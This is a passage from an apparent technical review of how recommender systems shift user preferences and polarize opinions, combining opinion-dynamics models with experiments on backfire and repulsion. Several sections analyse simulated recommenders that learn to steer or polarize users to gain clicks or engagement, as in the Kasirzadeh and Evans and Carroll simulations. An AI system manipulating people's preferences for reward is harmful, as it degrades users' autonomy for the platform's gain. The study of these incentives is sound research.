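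The recommender needs no prior information about the user's tastes. It can repeat one item for a while and, if the ratings are mostly negative, switch to an item that points the other way. Dean and Morgenstern show that with noisy ratings, the expected loss from this procedure grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, if the user likes one of the two items and dislikes the other.

If the recommender gives each user their closest item, the users near each item converge on it, and the population need not split into two camps. Dean and Morgenstern call this disappearance of differences among nearby users mode collapse. A large catalogue limits the effect because each user has a close match and doesn't move far.

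### Holding preferences still

Dean and Morgenstern then reward the recommender instead for keeping the user's preference close to its initial direction. Repeating the closest item works poorly unless that item matches the user's preference exactly, because the preference gradually turns toward the item. A random mix of items on different sides of the preference can work much better.

Suppose a user at (1, 0) sees items at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) with equal probability. Either item alone would eventually turn the user by 37°, but in a mix their sideways pulls cancel on average. To find where a mix leads, Dean and Morgenstern average the matrices $qq^\top$ of the items, weighted by their probabilities. If the user's steps shrink over time, the preference converges to the direction that this average matrix stretches most, its dominant eigenvector. In the example the matrix is

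$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the dominant direction is (1, 0), the user's own preference.

A balanced pair of items holds the user's preference in place only if both items lie within 45° of the user. With items at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), which lie outside that range, the two numbers on the diagonal become 0.36 and 0.64, and the dominant direction is (0, 1). The user likes both items, and their pulls cancel at the start, but any chance deviation grows until the user cares mostly about the second topic, either for or against it.

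If the steps don't shrink, the preference never settles completely. With a constant $\eta$ of 0.1, a rough calculation for the first pair of items gives a typical deviation of about 10°, still much less than 37°. The reward is lower, though, because ratings stay just under 0.8, whereas repeating either item would push them toward 1.

The theorem behind this method is more useful as a guide than as a guarantee. It assumes a step size of $\eta/(t+s)$ with a large offset $s$, and its upper bound on the error exceeds the largest possible error until after almost $30s$ recommendations. The recommender must also know the user's initial preference. Dean and Morgenstern give conditions under which it can infer this from ratings, even though collecting those ratings already changes the user's preference.

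### Extreme opinions without repulsion

Biased assimilation doesn't have to mean that disagreeable content repels. In the model from Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, people give agreeable evidence more weight. An opinion $x$ between 0 and 1 is a person's degree of support for one side of an issue. The content has a fixed position $s$, which means that a share $s$ of it supports that side and $1-s$ supports the other. The update is

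$$x(t+1) = \frac{w\,x(t) + x(t)^b\,s}{w + x(t)^b\,s + \big(1-x(t)\big)^b(1-s)}$$

where $w$ is the weight on the current opinion and $b$ is the bias parameter. At $b = 0$ both kinds of evidence count in full, and the rule is DeGroot's averaging. As $b$ rises, people discount evidence for the side they support less.

With $w = 1$ and perfectly balanced content, a person at 0.7 moves to 0.60 if $b = 0$, stays at 0.70 if $b = 1$ and moves to 0.73 if $b = 2$. The next table shows where opinions end up if the same content continues indefinitely.

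| Bias b | Start at 0.4, content balanced | Start at 0.4, content at 0.7 | Start at 0.2, content at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Below $b = 1$, everyone who starts between the extremes converges to the same opinion, which can be more extreme than the content. Above it, a threshold divides people who go to 1 from people who go to 0. Dandekar and colleagues give its position as

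$$\hat x = \frac{s^{1/(1-b)}}{s^{1/(1-b)} + (1-s)^{1/(1-b)}}$$

For $b = 2$, the dividing line $\hat x$ equals $1-s$, so it is 0.3 when the content is at 0.7. The paper states that $\hat x$ approaches $s$ as $b$ approaches 1, but its formula contradicts this unless the content is balanced. At $b = 1$, any imbalance in the content eventually moves everyone between the extremes to the side it favours.

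In network models, people respond to each other's opinions instead of to content. Dandekar and colleagues prove that plain averaging never increases disagreement between connected people, even if they listen mostly to those who think like them. In a simple network of two communities, each made up of like-minded people, disagreement increases when $b$ is at least 1. Xia, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of a Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics Model with Biased Assimilation*, find that even a weak bias makes agreement on the neutral opinion unstable and agreement at either extreme stable. A group whose members all start strongly in favour can therefore move to complete support.

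Dandekar and colleagues also analyse three simplified recommenders. One always recommends the item with the highest relevance score for the user, and it increases polarization whether or not users are biased. The other two pick a random item the user has liked and recommend something similar, and they increase polarization only if users are biased.

Users in this model can move away from content only if it is mixed. With $b = 2$ and $w = 1$, a person at 0.2 who sees content at 0.7 moves down to 0.19, because they give the 30% they agree with 16 times as much weight as the rest. If the content is entirely on the other side, at 1, it contains nothing they agree with, so they move up to 0.23, and after ten rounds they are above 0.9.

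Under the geometric rule, by contrast, an opponent who keeps seeing one-sided content becomes more opposed. Showing people a balanced mix of content would not distinguish the two models, because a mildly committed person can move to an extreme under both. An experiment to tell them apart has to show people only arguments from the opposing side.

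## Whether people move away from content they disagree with

The geometric rule assumes repulsion, meaning that people who see content they disagree with come to disagree with it more. Hązła and colleagues based the rule on biased assimilation, the tendency to judge evidence more harshly when it conflicts with one's views. This is a weaker claim than repulsion, because a supporter of the death penalty can dismiss a study against it as badly designed and still become slightly less sure of their position.

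Attitude polarization, in which people with opposite views read the same mixed evidence and end up further apart, does not imply repulsion. Each reader may find the evidence for their own view more persuasive than the evidence against it. Experiments give good support for biased assimilation, find attitude polarization only under some conditions, and rarely find repulsion.

### Harsh judgement and real change

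The classic experiment is *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They gave 24 student supporters and 24 student opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one that found it deterred murder and one that found it did not. Both groups thought the study on their own side was more convincing. Afterwards, supporters said they had become more supportive, and opponents more opposed.

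The experiment can't show repulsion because every student read evidence for both sides, and the study each group agreed with could have moved that group by itself. The measure of change was also weak, because the students estimated how far their own attitudes had moved. Someone who has just spent several minutes criticising an opposing study may well conclude that they feel more strongly, even if they don't.

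Later researchers compared attitudes measured before and after reading. In 1993, Arthur Miller, John McHoskey and colleagues found that people reported that their own attitudes had polarized, but the before-and-after measurements showed little sign of it. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao (1996) found that only a minority of people polarized, and that thinking about the topic could have the same effect as reading mixed evidence. Dandekar and colleagues nevertheless cite the 1993 paper as one of several that reproduced the original finding.

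Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found better evidence of polarization in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006). They measured students' attitudes to gun control and affirmative action before and after the students read arguments from both sides. People with strong prior views and people who knew a lot about politics became more extreme. When participants could choose what to read, they also preferred sources on their own side, even though they had been told to be even-handed. This can make people more extreme even if opposing arguments never push them further away.

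### Corrections and arguments from one side

To test for repulsion, researchers have to show some people evidence against their view and compare them with people who did not see it. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler did this in *When Corrections Fail* (2010) with invented news articles, some of which corrected a political misperception, such as the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. Conservatives who read that correction believed the claim more than conservatives who did not, a result known as a backfire effect.

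Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the same effect in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), with more than 10,100 participants across 52 issues. They found no correction that made people believe a false claim more strongly. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) summarises this later work as showing that backfires are rare and that corrections generally move beliefs toward the facts.

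Corrections are an imperfect test of the geometric rule because people can accept a fact without changing their opinion. A voter may accept that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and still support the war. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock tested attitudes as well, in three survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. One used a nationally representative sample. None of the three produced evidence of backlash, even under conditions that should have favoured it.

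In *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (2020), Briony Swire-Thompson, Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer reviewed the literature and concluded that the effect is not robust. They also stressed the need for more reliable measures. Random error can make a correction seem to backfire when it has worked. Suppose a correction lowers everyone's belief by 3 points on a 100-point scale, but each answer, before and after, contains random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. About 34% of people will then appear to believe the claim more strongly.

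In the 2025 chatbot study, participants discussed a policy with a language model that used only factual information but argued from a particular set of values. When those values opposed a participant's prior stance, some participants reported becoming more committed to it. The study interprets this as a backfire caused by a threat to people's values. That may be right, but some people will appear to become more committed in almost any experiment, so the useful comparison is with similar people who did not have the conversation.

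The average opinion can move toward a message even when some people move away from it. If 80% of people move 3 points toward a message and 20% move 2 points away, the average still moves 2 points toward it. Researchers can look for such a minority by comparing groups that should react differently, such as supporters and opponents of a policy. Coppock did this across many experiments in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) and found that the groups generally moved in the same direction and by similar amounts.

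The table compares this pattern with several update rules. A supporter at 0.7 and an opponent at 0.3 both see a message at 1. For the geometric rule, their inner products with the message start at 0.4 and −0.4, and the table shows the results converted back to the scale from 0 to 1.

| Update rule | Supporter's movement | Opponent's movement | Gap afterwards, from 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, γ = 0.1 | +0.030 | +0.070 | 0.36 |
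| Biased assimilation, b = 1, w = 9 | +0.022 | +0.023 | 0.40 |
| Biased assimilation, b = 2, w = 9 | +0.015 | +0.007 | 0.41 |
| Geometric rule, η = 0.1 | +0.016 | −0.016 | 0.43 |

Coppock's pattern fits the model of Dandekar and colleagues with a bias of about 1, but not plain averaging, in which the opponent should move more than twice as far. With a bias of 2, the two people end up further apart even though both move toward the message, so a widening gap does not establish repulsion. Only the geometric rule moves the opponent away from the message.

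### A month of opposing tweets

The best evidence for repulsion comes from a field experiment, *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018). It recruited 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. Participants answered ten policy questions on a seven-point scale. A week later, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow a bot for a month, without telling them what it would post. The bot retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media outlets and campaign groups on the other side. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the tweets.

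Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than the control group ($p = 0.008$). Democrats who received it ended up 0.02 points more liberal, a difference that could easily be chance. Bail and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that conservatives would be more prone to backfire. Republicans did move about 0.10 points further away than Democrats, but the published figures imply a standard error of about 0.05 for that difference, so its statistical significance is borderline.

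A shift of 0.12 is 2% of the scale's range. The paper also gives larger estimates for Republicans who complied with the experiment more fully.

| Group of Republicans | Number in group | Estimated movement away | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the offer | 316 | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Followed the bot all month | 181 | 0.19 | 2.73 |
| Answered some quiz questions correctly | 121 | 0.31 | 2.73 |
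| Answered all quiz questions correctly | 53 | 0.60 | 2.53 |

Most of this increase comes from how the effect is calculated, not from people moving further when they saw more tweets. The method attributes the whole average effect of the offer to the people who complied, so the estimated effect per person is larger when fewer people complied. For example, dividing 0.12 by 121/316 gives the 0.31 in the table. The t-statistics barely change because every row relies on essentially the same comparison between treatment and control.

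Bail and colleagues could not identify what caused the shift. It might have come from seeing more politics of any kind, or from a reaction to the women and ethnic minorities whose messages the liberal bot retweeted. The bots retweeted only prominent accounts, whose owners tend to be more polarized than ordinary voters, and the researchers paid people to follow accounts they might otherwise have ignored. Bail and colleagues warn against concluding that opposing views increase polarization in all settings.

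Even if repulsion caused the whole shift, participants moved far more slowly than simulated users do. Suppose a Republican starts at 5 on the seven-point scale, a third of the way from the midpoint to the conservative end, so their inner product with a liberal message is −1/3. Under the geometric rule with $\eta = 0.1$, one or two messages would produce the 0.12 shift, and about six would produce the 0.60 shift. The bot sent roughly 720 messages in the month. If participants saw them all, the two shifts correspond to an $\eta$ of about 0.0002 and 0.0008. If they saw one in ten, $\eta$ would be about 0.002 and 0.008, still far below 0.1.

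### Testing distance and dislike separately

A political message from an opponent usually expresses a view far from a person's own and comes from someone they dislike. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, separated the effects of distance and dislike. The paper is the published version of the experiments cited in the discussion of confidence bounds as support for a linear effect of distance.

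In the first experiment, 89 sociology students in the Netherlands gave their opinions on 31 issues as percentages. Each then saw one other person's opinion on an issue, with no other information about that person, and answered again. Across 617 exchanges, the further the other opinion was from their own, the more people moved toward it. The fitted curve predicts that people move about 10 points toward an opinion 50 points away and about 21 points toward one 100 points away.

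People who already agreed with the other person moved away by 4 points on average. Takács and colleagues describe this as a small differentiation effect, which would suggest that people wanted to be different. But ordinary inconsistency would produce the same result, because any change of answer by someone who agrees exactly counts as a move away.

The ends of the scale create the opposite problem at large distances. A student at 95 who sees an opinion at 5 can move only 5 points away from it but 90 points toward it. If answers vary at random, such students will on average move toward the other opinion even when it has no influence on them. Neither experiment had a control group that answered twice without seeing another opinion, which would have shown how much of the movement was due to this effect.

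The second experiment tested whether students move away from the opinions of people they dislike. Students interacted in pairs through computers, and those in one condition found out whether their partner studied a different subject, had betrayed them in a cooperation game or had sent them a stigmatizing message. After seeing their partner's opinion, these students moved away from it in 8.7% of 470 cases and toward it in 33.0%. Students in the ordinary condition moved away in 7.4% of 380 cases and toward it in 34.7%. Neither difference between the conditions is meaningful.

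However, the students' average liking for their partners fell only from 60 to 57 on a scale from 0 to 100, which is still above the midpoint. Takács and colleagues say it is unclear whether they created real dislike. The experiment shows that making people like a stranger slightly less does not cause repulsion, but it provides little evidence about how people react to a politician they despise.

*Polarization on Social Media*, the later experiment by Keijzer, Mäs and Flache, used statistical models that take the ends of the scale into account. It recruited people on Facebook and measured their opinions before and after they read arguments from different ideological positions. The main result was again that people moved toward the other opinion. It also found weak evidence of repulsion, but only when disagreement was very large.

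### Hostile sources, group identity and long exposure

People who think repulsion occurs can reply that most of these experiments removed the conditions that cause it. A calm correction in a survey is very unlike months of insults from the other party. Takács and colleagues deliberately avoided any mention of groups and told participants almost nothing about one another. On this view, Bail and colleagues found repulsion because their experiment used partisan sources and lasted a month.

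Hostile content affects how people feel about their political opponents. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day field experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved them up or down in people's feeds. This shifted people's feelings toward the other party by two points on a 100-point scale, and the effect did not detectably differ between the parties.

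That is evidence about affective polarization (dislike of the other side), not about opinions on policy. A voter can come to dislike the other party more without changing their view on taxes. A simulation that uses one number for a user's politics cannot separate the two, so it would have to treat growing dislike as a more extreme opinion.

Group identity is a more promising explanation for movement away from opposing views. According to Starnini and colleagues, the weak repulsion in *Polarization on Social Media* appeared only when strong disagreement and ideological difference combined. Takács and colleagues point out a flaw in several older experiments on groups that seem to offer much stronger support. Participants saw opposing views from the other group alongside more extreme versions of their own views from their own group, so attraction to their own group could explain the movement.

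Suppose someone at 60 learns that their own group is at 80 and the other group is at 20. They move 20% of the way toward their own group, which adds 4 points, and 5% of the way toward the other group, which subtracts 2. They end up at 62, further from the other group, although both groups attracted them. An update rule with repulsion would fit this result, but it would wrongly predict that they move away from the other group when a recommender shows them only that group's content.

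A better design varies group membership and agreement independently. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) does this, with agreement within a person's own party as the baseline because that is the most common kind of political conversation. At least four weeks later, 1,627 participants (82% of the original sample) completed a second survey, presented as an unrelated study, about their feelings toward the parties and their own positions. As the title states, the overall finding is that breaking the usual link between party and opinion reduces polarization. If group identity causes repulsion, a distant view could repel a user when it comes from an opponent but attract them when it comes from an ally. Models that describe content only by its political position cannot represent this difference.

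There is less support for the idea that long exposure pushes people away. Starnini and colleagues describe experiments on Facebook and Instagram that lasted three months around the 2020 US election. In one, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced the amount of content people saw from politically like-minded sources. This did not reduce polarized or extreme attitudes, although critics of echo chambers had predicted it would. There was also no clear sign that it made people more extreme, which might be expected if repulsion built up over time. The results may not apply to the platforms' normal operation, since Meta had special measures against misinformation in place at the time.

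Direct contact seems to reduce dislike of the other side more than exposure to posts does. Hobolt and colleagues (2024) had people in Britain discuss immigration policy over video. Opinions became more extreme and dislike of the other side grew after discussions among like-minded people, while discussions in mixed groups reduced that dislike. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people generally move away from opposing views, although people may restrain themselves more in a conversation than they would on a feed.

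### Consequences for models that use repulsion

The geometric model of Hązła and colleagues depends most heavily on repulsion, because an item and its exact opposite have the same effect on a user. Hązła and colleagues defend this assumption by citing an experiment by Bail and colleagues, in which people followed a bot from the opposing side. One group moved slightly further from that side's views, and the other showed no clear movement. The experiment had no condition in which people followed a bot from their own side, so it can't establish that opposing content polarizes people as strongly as agreeable content does.

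The polarization theorems of Alidou and colleagues hold even when repulsion is weak, but the experiments mostly suggest that people move toward the views they see, even views they reject. Representing that result requires reversing the sign of the effect for most users, not just making the repulsion parameter smaller, and the theorems do not cover such a population.

Dean and Morgenstern's results for personalised feeds depend only partly on repulsion. A recommender that repeats an item the user already likes relies on attraction, so the user would still drift toward that item without repulsion. Their method of switching to the opposite item after mostly negative ratings depends more on repulsion. Under the geometric rule, showing the user the disliked item first makes them like its opposite more. If disliked items instead attract people slightly, showing one first makes the user like its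 opposite less.

The model of Dandekar and colleagues can polarize people without repulsion, but only if the bias is at least 1 in a network of like-minded communities, or above 1 when everyone sees the same fixed content. Coppock's results suggest a value close to 1, and the before-and-after studies of mixed evidence suggest that only some people have a bias above 1. A simulation could give a higher bias to users with strong views and political knowledge, as Taber and Lodge's results imply.

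Mladenov and colleagues and Curmei and colleagues use rules that push simulated users away from poor or disappointing items, but experiments on political disagreement do not test those rules.

Researchers continue to build models with political repulsion, though some now acknowledge the doubts about it. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) presents repulsion as a possible explanation for the shift among Republicans in the Twitter experiment. It describes the mechanism as empirically contested and its comparison with the experiment as only qualitative, with no parameters calibrated to data. In the model, showing users more opposing content increases polarization when repulsion dominates. *Polarization on Social Media* reached the opposite conclusion with a simulation based on the responses measured in its experiment. In that simulation,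 less personalization exposed users to more opposing views and reduced polarization.

Starnini and colleagues describe an experiment by Mäs and Flache (2013) which showed that exchanging arguments for and against a position can polarize opinions without repulsion. Someone who leans slightly in favour of a policy and talks to like-minded people hears new arguments for it and becomes more favourable. A recommender that selects arguments that support a user's existing view could have the same effect.

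Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that recommendations from the opposing side make users more polarized. They cite the Twitter experiment by Bail and colleagues and *Breaking the Social Media Prism* (2021), a book by the experiment's lead author, Christopher Bail. The book discusses the same experiment and adds interviews, so the two works provide much less evidence than two independent findings would.

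The simulation also goes well beyond what the experiment found. It applies the effect equally to left-wing and right-wing users, while the experiment found a clear effect only among Republicans. Its recommender does most of its polarizing within about seven or eight items, the second quarter of a run of 30 recommendations, while the experiment sent 24 messages a day for a month. Kasirzadeh and Evans say their model is greatly simplified and is meant to test whether a recommender would exploit such an effect. The assumption is fair for that purpose, but their claim that the dynamics are rooted in authentic sociological findings is too strong.

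In their formula, seeing a right-wing article multiplies a left-wing user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1. The probability of clicking on right-wing articles stays the same, so the formula doesn't quite describe repulsion, either. Bail and colleagues measured opinions about policy and did not test whether people became keener to read their own side.

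Bail and colleagues could not rule out that people reacted to seeing more politics of any kind. In the simulation, if any political article made left-wing users more likely to click on left-wing content, the recommender could polarize them with left-wing articles that they already wanted to read, without losing clicks by showing them right-wing ones.

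## When the reward makes steering pay

A planning recommender has a reason to give up clicks now to change a user's tastes only if the new tastes bring more reward later. The update rule determines which tastes the recommender can produce and how fast. Whether those tastes bring more reward depends on the reward function, the catalogue and the rule for how users click, which researchers must also choose.

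### The best attainable reward

Let $r(s,a)$ be the expected reward from showing item $a$ to a user in state $s$. The best attainable reward in that state is the highest value any available item can give:

$$m(s) = \max_a r(s,a)$$

Suppose $m(s)$ equals the same number $M$ in every state the user can reach. No recommender can then earn more than $M$ in any round, or more than $TM$ over $T$ rounds. A myopic recommender that knows the user's state picks the best item every time and earns exactly $M$ per round, so no plan can beat it, however strongly recommendations affect the user. This also holds with a discount factor, because the comparison holds in each round.

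If $m(s)$ varies, planning can add at most $T$ times the difference between the highest and lowest values of $m(s)$. For example, if users click on their best item between 60% and 65% of the time, depending on their state, planning adds at most five clicks per 100 recommendations.

Even when the condition holds, a myopic recommender can change users' tastes as a by-product, and a planner that gets the same reward either way has no reason to avoid changing them. The condition removes the incentive to steer only if the recommender also knows the user's state and can choose an item for that user alone. Otherwise, it can gain by making users easier to predict or more alike, as the planner of Sprenger and colleagues did when it had to send everyone the same message.

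The table applies the condition to several combinations of reward and catalogue.

| Reward and catalogue | Best attainable reward in one state | In another state | Can steering add reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product, free vector length, an item of length 1 in every direction | 0.5 for a preference of length 0.5 | 1 for a preference of length 1 | Yes, by strengthening tastes |
| Inner product, length fixed at 1, an item in every direction | 1 | 1 | No |
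| Inner product, length fixed at 1, items only at (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.71 for a user halfway between them | 1 for a user at either item | Yes, by moving users to stocked items |
| Click probability that rises with extremity, ½ + ½ × distance from neutral | 50% for a neutral user | 100% for an extreme user | Yes, by making users more extreme |
| Length fixed at 1, slate with equal amounts of all content on a circle, softmax choice | 0.45 where β = 1 | 0.86 where β = 4 | Yes, by moving users to where they choose more reliably |
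| Length fixed at 1, items at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the second worth 30% more to the platform | 1 at the first item | 1.3 at the second | Yes, by moving users to the item that pays more |

The first two rows differ only in whether a preference vector can change length. Dean and Morgenstern's recommender works with vectors of fixed length, so steering can't increase its reward if the catalogue is complete. It can already get the maximum reward by showing each user an exact match, which leaves the preference unchanged.

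Even where the answer is yes, a planner may act the same way as a myopic recommender. Take the linear drift rule with items of length 1. After the user sees $x$, the value of any item $y$ is $(1-\gamma)\,u\cdot y + \gamma\,x\cdot y$, which is at most $(1-\gamma)\,m(u) + \gamma$. Showing the user's current favourite reaches this limit, so the item with the highest immediate reward also leads to the best next state. A planner has to give up immediate reward only if another final state yields more reward, as with the advertising premium, or if reaching the best state requires first showing content the user doesn't want.

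### Extreme opinions without a planner

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, give the clearest case in which steering raises reward at no cost. In each round, a news aggregator shows the user one article, either for a position ($p = 1$) or against it ($p = -1$). The user's opinion $o$ lies between −1 and 1 and follows the anchored averaging rule. The probability of a click is

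$$\theta = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,o\,p$$

A neutral user clicks on half of all articles. A user with opinion $o = 1$ clicks on every article in favour and none against, so the highest possible reward from a user with opinion $o$ is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12|o|$.

Suppose a user's innate opinion is 0.2 and $\alpha = \gamma = 0.1$. An article in favour has a 60% chance of a click and one against has a 40% chance, so a myopic recommender that knows the opinion shows the article in favour. As it keeps doing so, the opinion rises toward 0.6 and the chance of a click toward 80%.

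A planner would choose the same articles. Let $o^+(t)$ be the opinion after $t$ articles in favour. If some other sequence has produced an opinion $o(t)$ that is no further from neutral than $o^+(t)$, then

$$|o(t+1)| \le \alpha\,o(0) + \beta\,|o(t)| + \gamma \le o^+(t+1)$$

Therefore, no other sequence can make the user more extreme at any point, so none can earn more in any round. The model shows how a recommender can make opinions more extreme by serving content that matches users' existing leanings, without giving up reward in any round to do so.

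The recommender that Rossi and colleagues simulate has no access to the user's opinion. It counts clicks and usually shows the position with the higher click rate so far, but with a fixed probability it picks a position at random. Rossi and colleagues find that more randomness makes opinions less extreme but also reduces clicks. The table shows this trade-off for the user above, once the recommender has settled on articles in favour.

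| Share of recommendations picked at random | Average long-run opinion | Long-run click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 80% |
| 20% | 0.50 | 70% |
| 50% | 0.35 | 59% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 50% |

A recommender that learns from clicks can also settle on the wrong side. If this user happens to click on a few early articles against the position, the recommender may keep recommending such articles until the opinion approaches −0.4. The user then clicks on 70% of articles against and 30% of those in favour, so the click data supports the mistake. A planner given the innate opinion would switch back to articles in favour, sacrificing clicks only to correct the earlier error. It would lose about 1.3 expected clicks over the next eight rounds and recover them by about round 25.

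In this model, a headline changes the user's opinion whether or not the user clicks. Rossi and colleagues made this assumption to isolate the recommender's effect. If only clicked articles changed opinions, a user with an opinion of 0.2 would click on more articles in favour than against even in a random feed, and opinions would drift without any personalisation.

It is less clear why extreme users should earn more. When articles can take only the positions 1 and −1, the click formula is identical to

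$$\theta = 1 - \tfrac12\,|o - p|$$

which depends on the distance between the user and the article. The two formulas come apart once the catalogue includes moderate articles. Under the distance formula, a user at 0.2 always clicks on an article at 0.2, so the best attainable reward is 100% for everyone and steering adds nothing. Under the original formula, the same user clicks on that article 52% of the time and extremity still pays.

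Rossi and colleagues describe the user as preferring articles close to their own opinion, which fits the distance formula. Extreme users' advantage could therefore come from the lack of moderate articles rather than from greater enthusiasm among partisans. Davidson and Ye's watch-time formula has to assume greater enthusiasm, because it multiplies the opinion by the position even though moderate videos are available.

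### Losing clicks now to win more later

In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a recommender has to show users content they dislike to make them click more later, so planning and myopic recommenders behave differently. Each run has 30 recommendations, and each click gives a reward of 1. An opposing article multiplies a partisan's probability of clicking on their own side's articles by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, with a mean of 1.055. Kasirzadeh and Evans cap every click probability at 0.75 to keep users from clicking on everything.

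The strong left user starts with click probabilities of 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for the other two kinds. Showing this user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one costs 0.3 expected clicks. It raises the probability of a click on each later left-wing article by $0.4 \times 0.055 = 0.022$. The sacrifice pays if

$$0.022\,n > 0.3$$

where $n$ is the number of left-wing articles still to come, so at least 14 must follow.

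If the factor always equals its average, a recommender that shows $k$ right-wing articles first and left-wing ones afterwards earns

$$0.1\,k + (30-k)\,\min\!\big(0.75,\; 0.4\times 1.055^{k}\big)$$

This gives 12.0 clicks with no right-wing articles, 14.1 with seven, and a maximum of 14.8 with 11. Beyond that, the limit of 0.75 removes the benefit of adding more, and clicks fall to 12.8 with 15.

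The simulated recommender isn't told which of the five kinds of user it faces. With a left-wing user, it spends about the first quarter of the run testing centrist and left-wing articles, shows mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter, and shows left-wing ones for the rest. The same calculation predicts this timing well. If testing takes seven recommendations, 23 remain, and the best number of right-wing articles falls from 11 to seven. Those 23 recommendations then earn 10.0 clicks, compared with 9.2 if they are all left-wing articles.

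The gain of 0.8 clicks is small, which would explain why Kasirzadeh and Evans found that the learned policy and a crude baseline earned similar rewards. The baseline recommends at random for the first third of the run and then always uses the source with the best click rate. On a rough calculation, the learned policy earns 11.8 clicks from the strong left user, and the baseline earns 11.7 if it correctly identifies that source. The baseline gets some of these clicks by accidentally polarizing the user, because about a third of its random recommendations are right-wing. A recommender that was given the user's preferences at the start and never polarized the user would earn 12.0.

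Kasirzadeh and Evans see the near-tie as another cause for concern, because repeated training led to the polarizing policy even though other policies earned about as much. The near-tie also means the incentive to polarize is weak. By the same calculation, a penalty of 0.2 clicks for each opposing article would remove it.

They trained the recommender with a simple form of Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. They chose it over the neural-network version that large platforms would use because it provably converges to the best policy. The choice was sensible for testing whether an incentive exists, but it weakens the comparison with industrial systems, which might never find an advantage of less than one click per run.

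The incentive also depends on how long the user stays and how long the effect lasts. With 14 or fewer recommendations per run, polarizing the strong left user would never increase the total reward. If the average factor were 1.005 instead of 1.055, the recommender would have to show 150 later left-wing articles to recover the reward lost on even the first right-wing one.

Real users can see thousands of recommendations, so even a weak effect could increase the total reward if it lasted. In the simulation, the increase in click probability from showing a right-wing article never fades. If it faded by more than about 7% per recommendation, showing one such article would reduce the total reward, however long the user stayed.

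Recommendations do not change the centrist user's click probabilities, so the best attainable reward is always 0.4 and the basic condition holds. As expected, the learned policy has no polarizing phase for this user, but it does polarize partisan users who did not appear in training, such as an "extremely left" user who starts at (0.5, 0.05, 0.05).

### Users who choose more reliably

In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the incentive to steer has a different source. Preferences and items are vectors of length 1 pointing in directions around a circle, and the catalogue covers every direction equally. If the recommender could show each user a single matching item, it would receive a reward of 1 in every state, so steering could not increase the reward.

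But the recommender has to choose one of six ready-made slates, each a mixture of content with a standard deviation of 60°, and the user picks from it partly at random. A user who more reliably picks content they prefer has higher average engagement with the same slate. Carroll and colleagues gave $\beta$, which controls this reliability, a peak of 1 at 80° and a peak of 4 at 270°. With a slate centred on the user's preference, average engagement would be about 0.74 at the first peak and 0.89 at the second.

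Carroll and colleagues give two general reasons why some preferences could yield more reward than others: there may be more content for them, or strong preferences may lead to more engagement than neutral ones. Neither applies in a simple form in the experiment, because the catalogue covers preferences evenly and a preference vector can't grow longer. The planner gains because some users choose more reliably and because it can't offer a slate of exact matches.

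The update rule adapts a theory of chosen preferences that Bernheim and colleagues published in 2021. Users first predict what the recommender will show them, and they overweight whatever is most common in the current slate. The simulation models this by cubing each type of content's share of the slate and rescaling the results to total 100%. A slate with 60% cooking and 40% politics leads the user to expect 77% cooking.

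Users then choose their next preference $u'$, with higher odds for a preference that has a higher value of

$$V(u') = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda\,x\cdot u + (1-\lambda)\,x\cdot u'\big]$$

where $u$ is the current preference, $x$ is an item the user expects to consume and $\lambda = 0.9$. The first term keeps users from adopting tastes that would lead them to consume things they now dislike. The second rewards tastes that suit the expected content, so someone who expects to see mostly sports has a reason to start liking sports.

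As printed, the paper draws $x$ directly from the slate the user expects. This would make the first term the same for every $u'$, and the current preference would not affect the next one. Presumably $x$ is meant to be the item the user would pick with the new preference, which fits the paper's explanation that users are drawn toward regions where they choose more reliably.

Because expectations depend on the slate, the recommender can change a user's tastes without the user consuming the target content. Users started at around 130°, which is 50° from the weaker peak and 140° from the stronger one. With random slates, most drifted toward the weaker peak. The planner moved them to the stronger one instead and got 31% more engagement than the myopic recommender. A user whose preference was still 130° would value an item at 270° at −0.77, so it's not surprising that the planner's users consumed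 little they would originally have wanted.

### Rewarding accurate predictions

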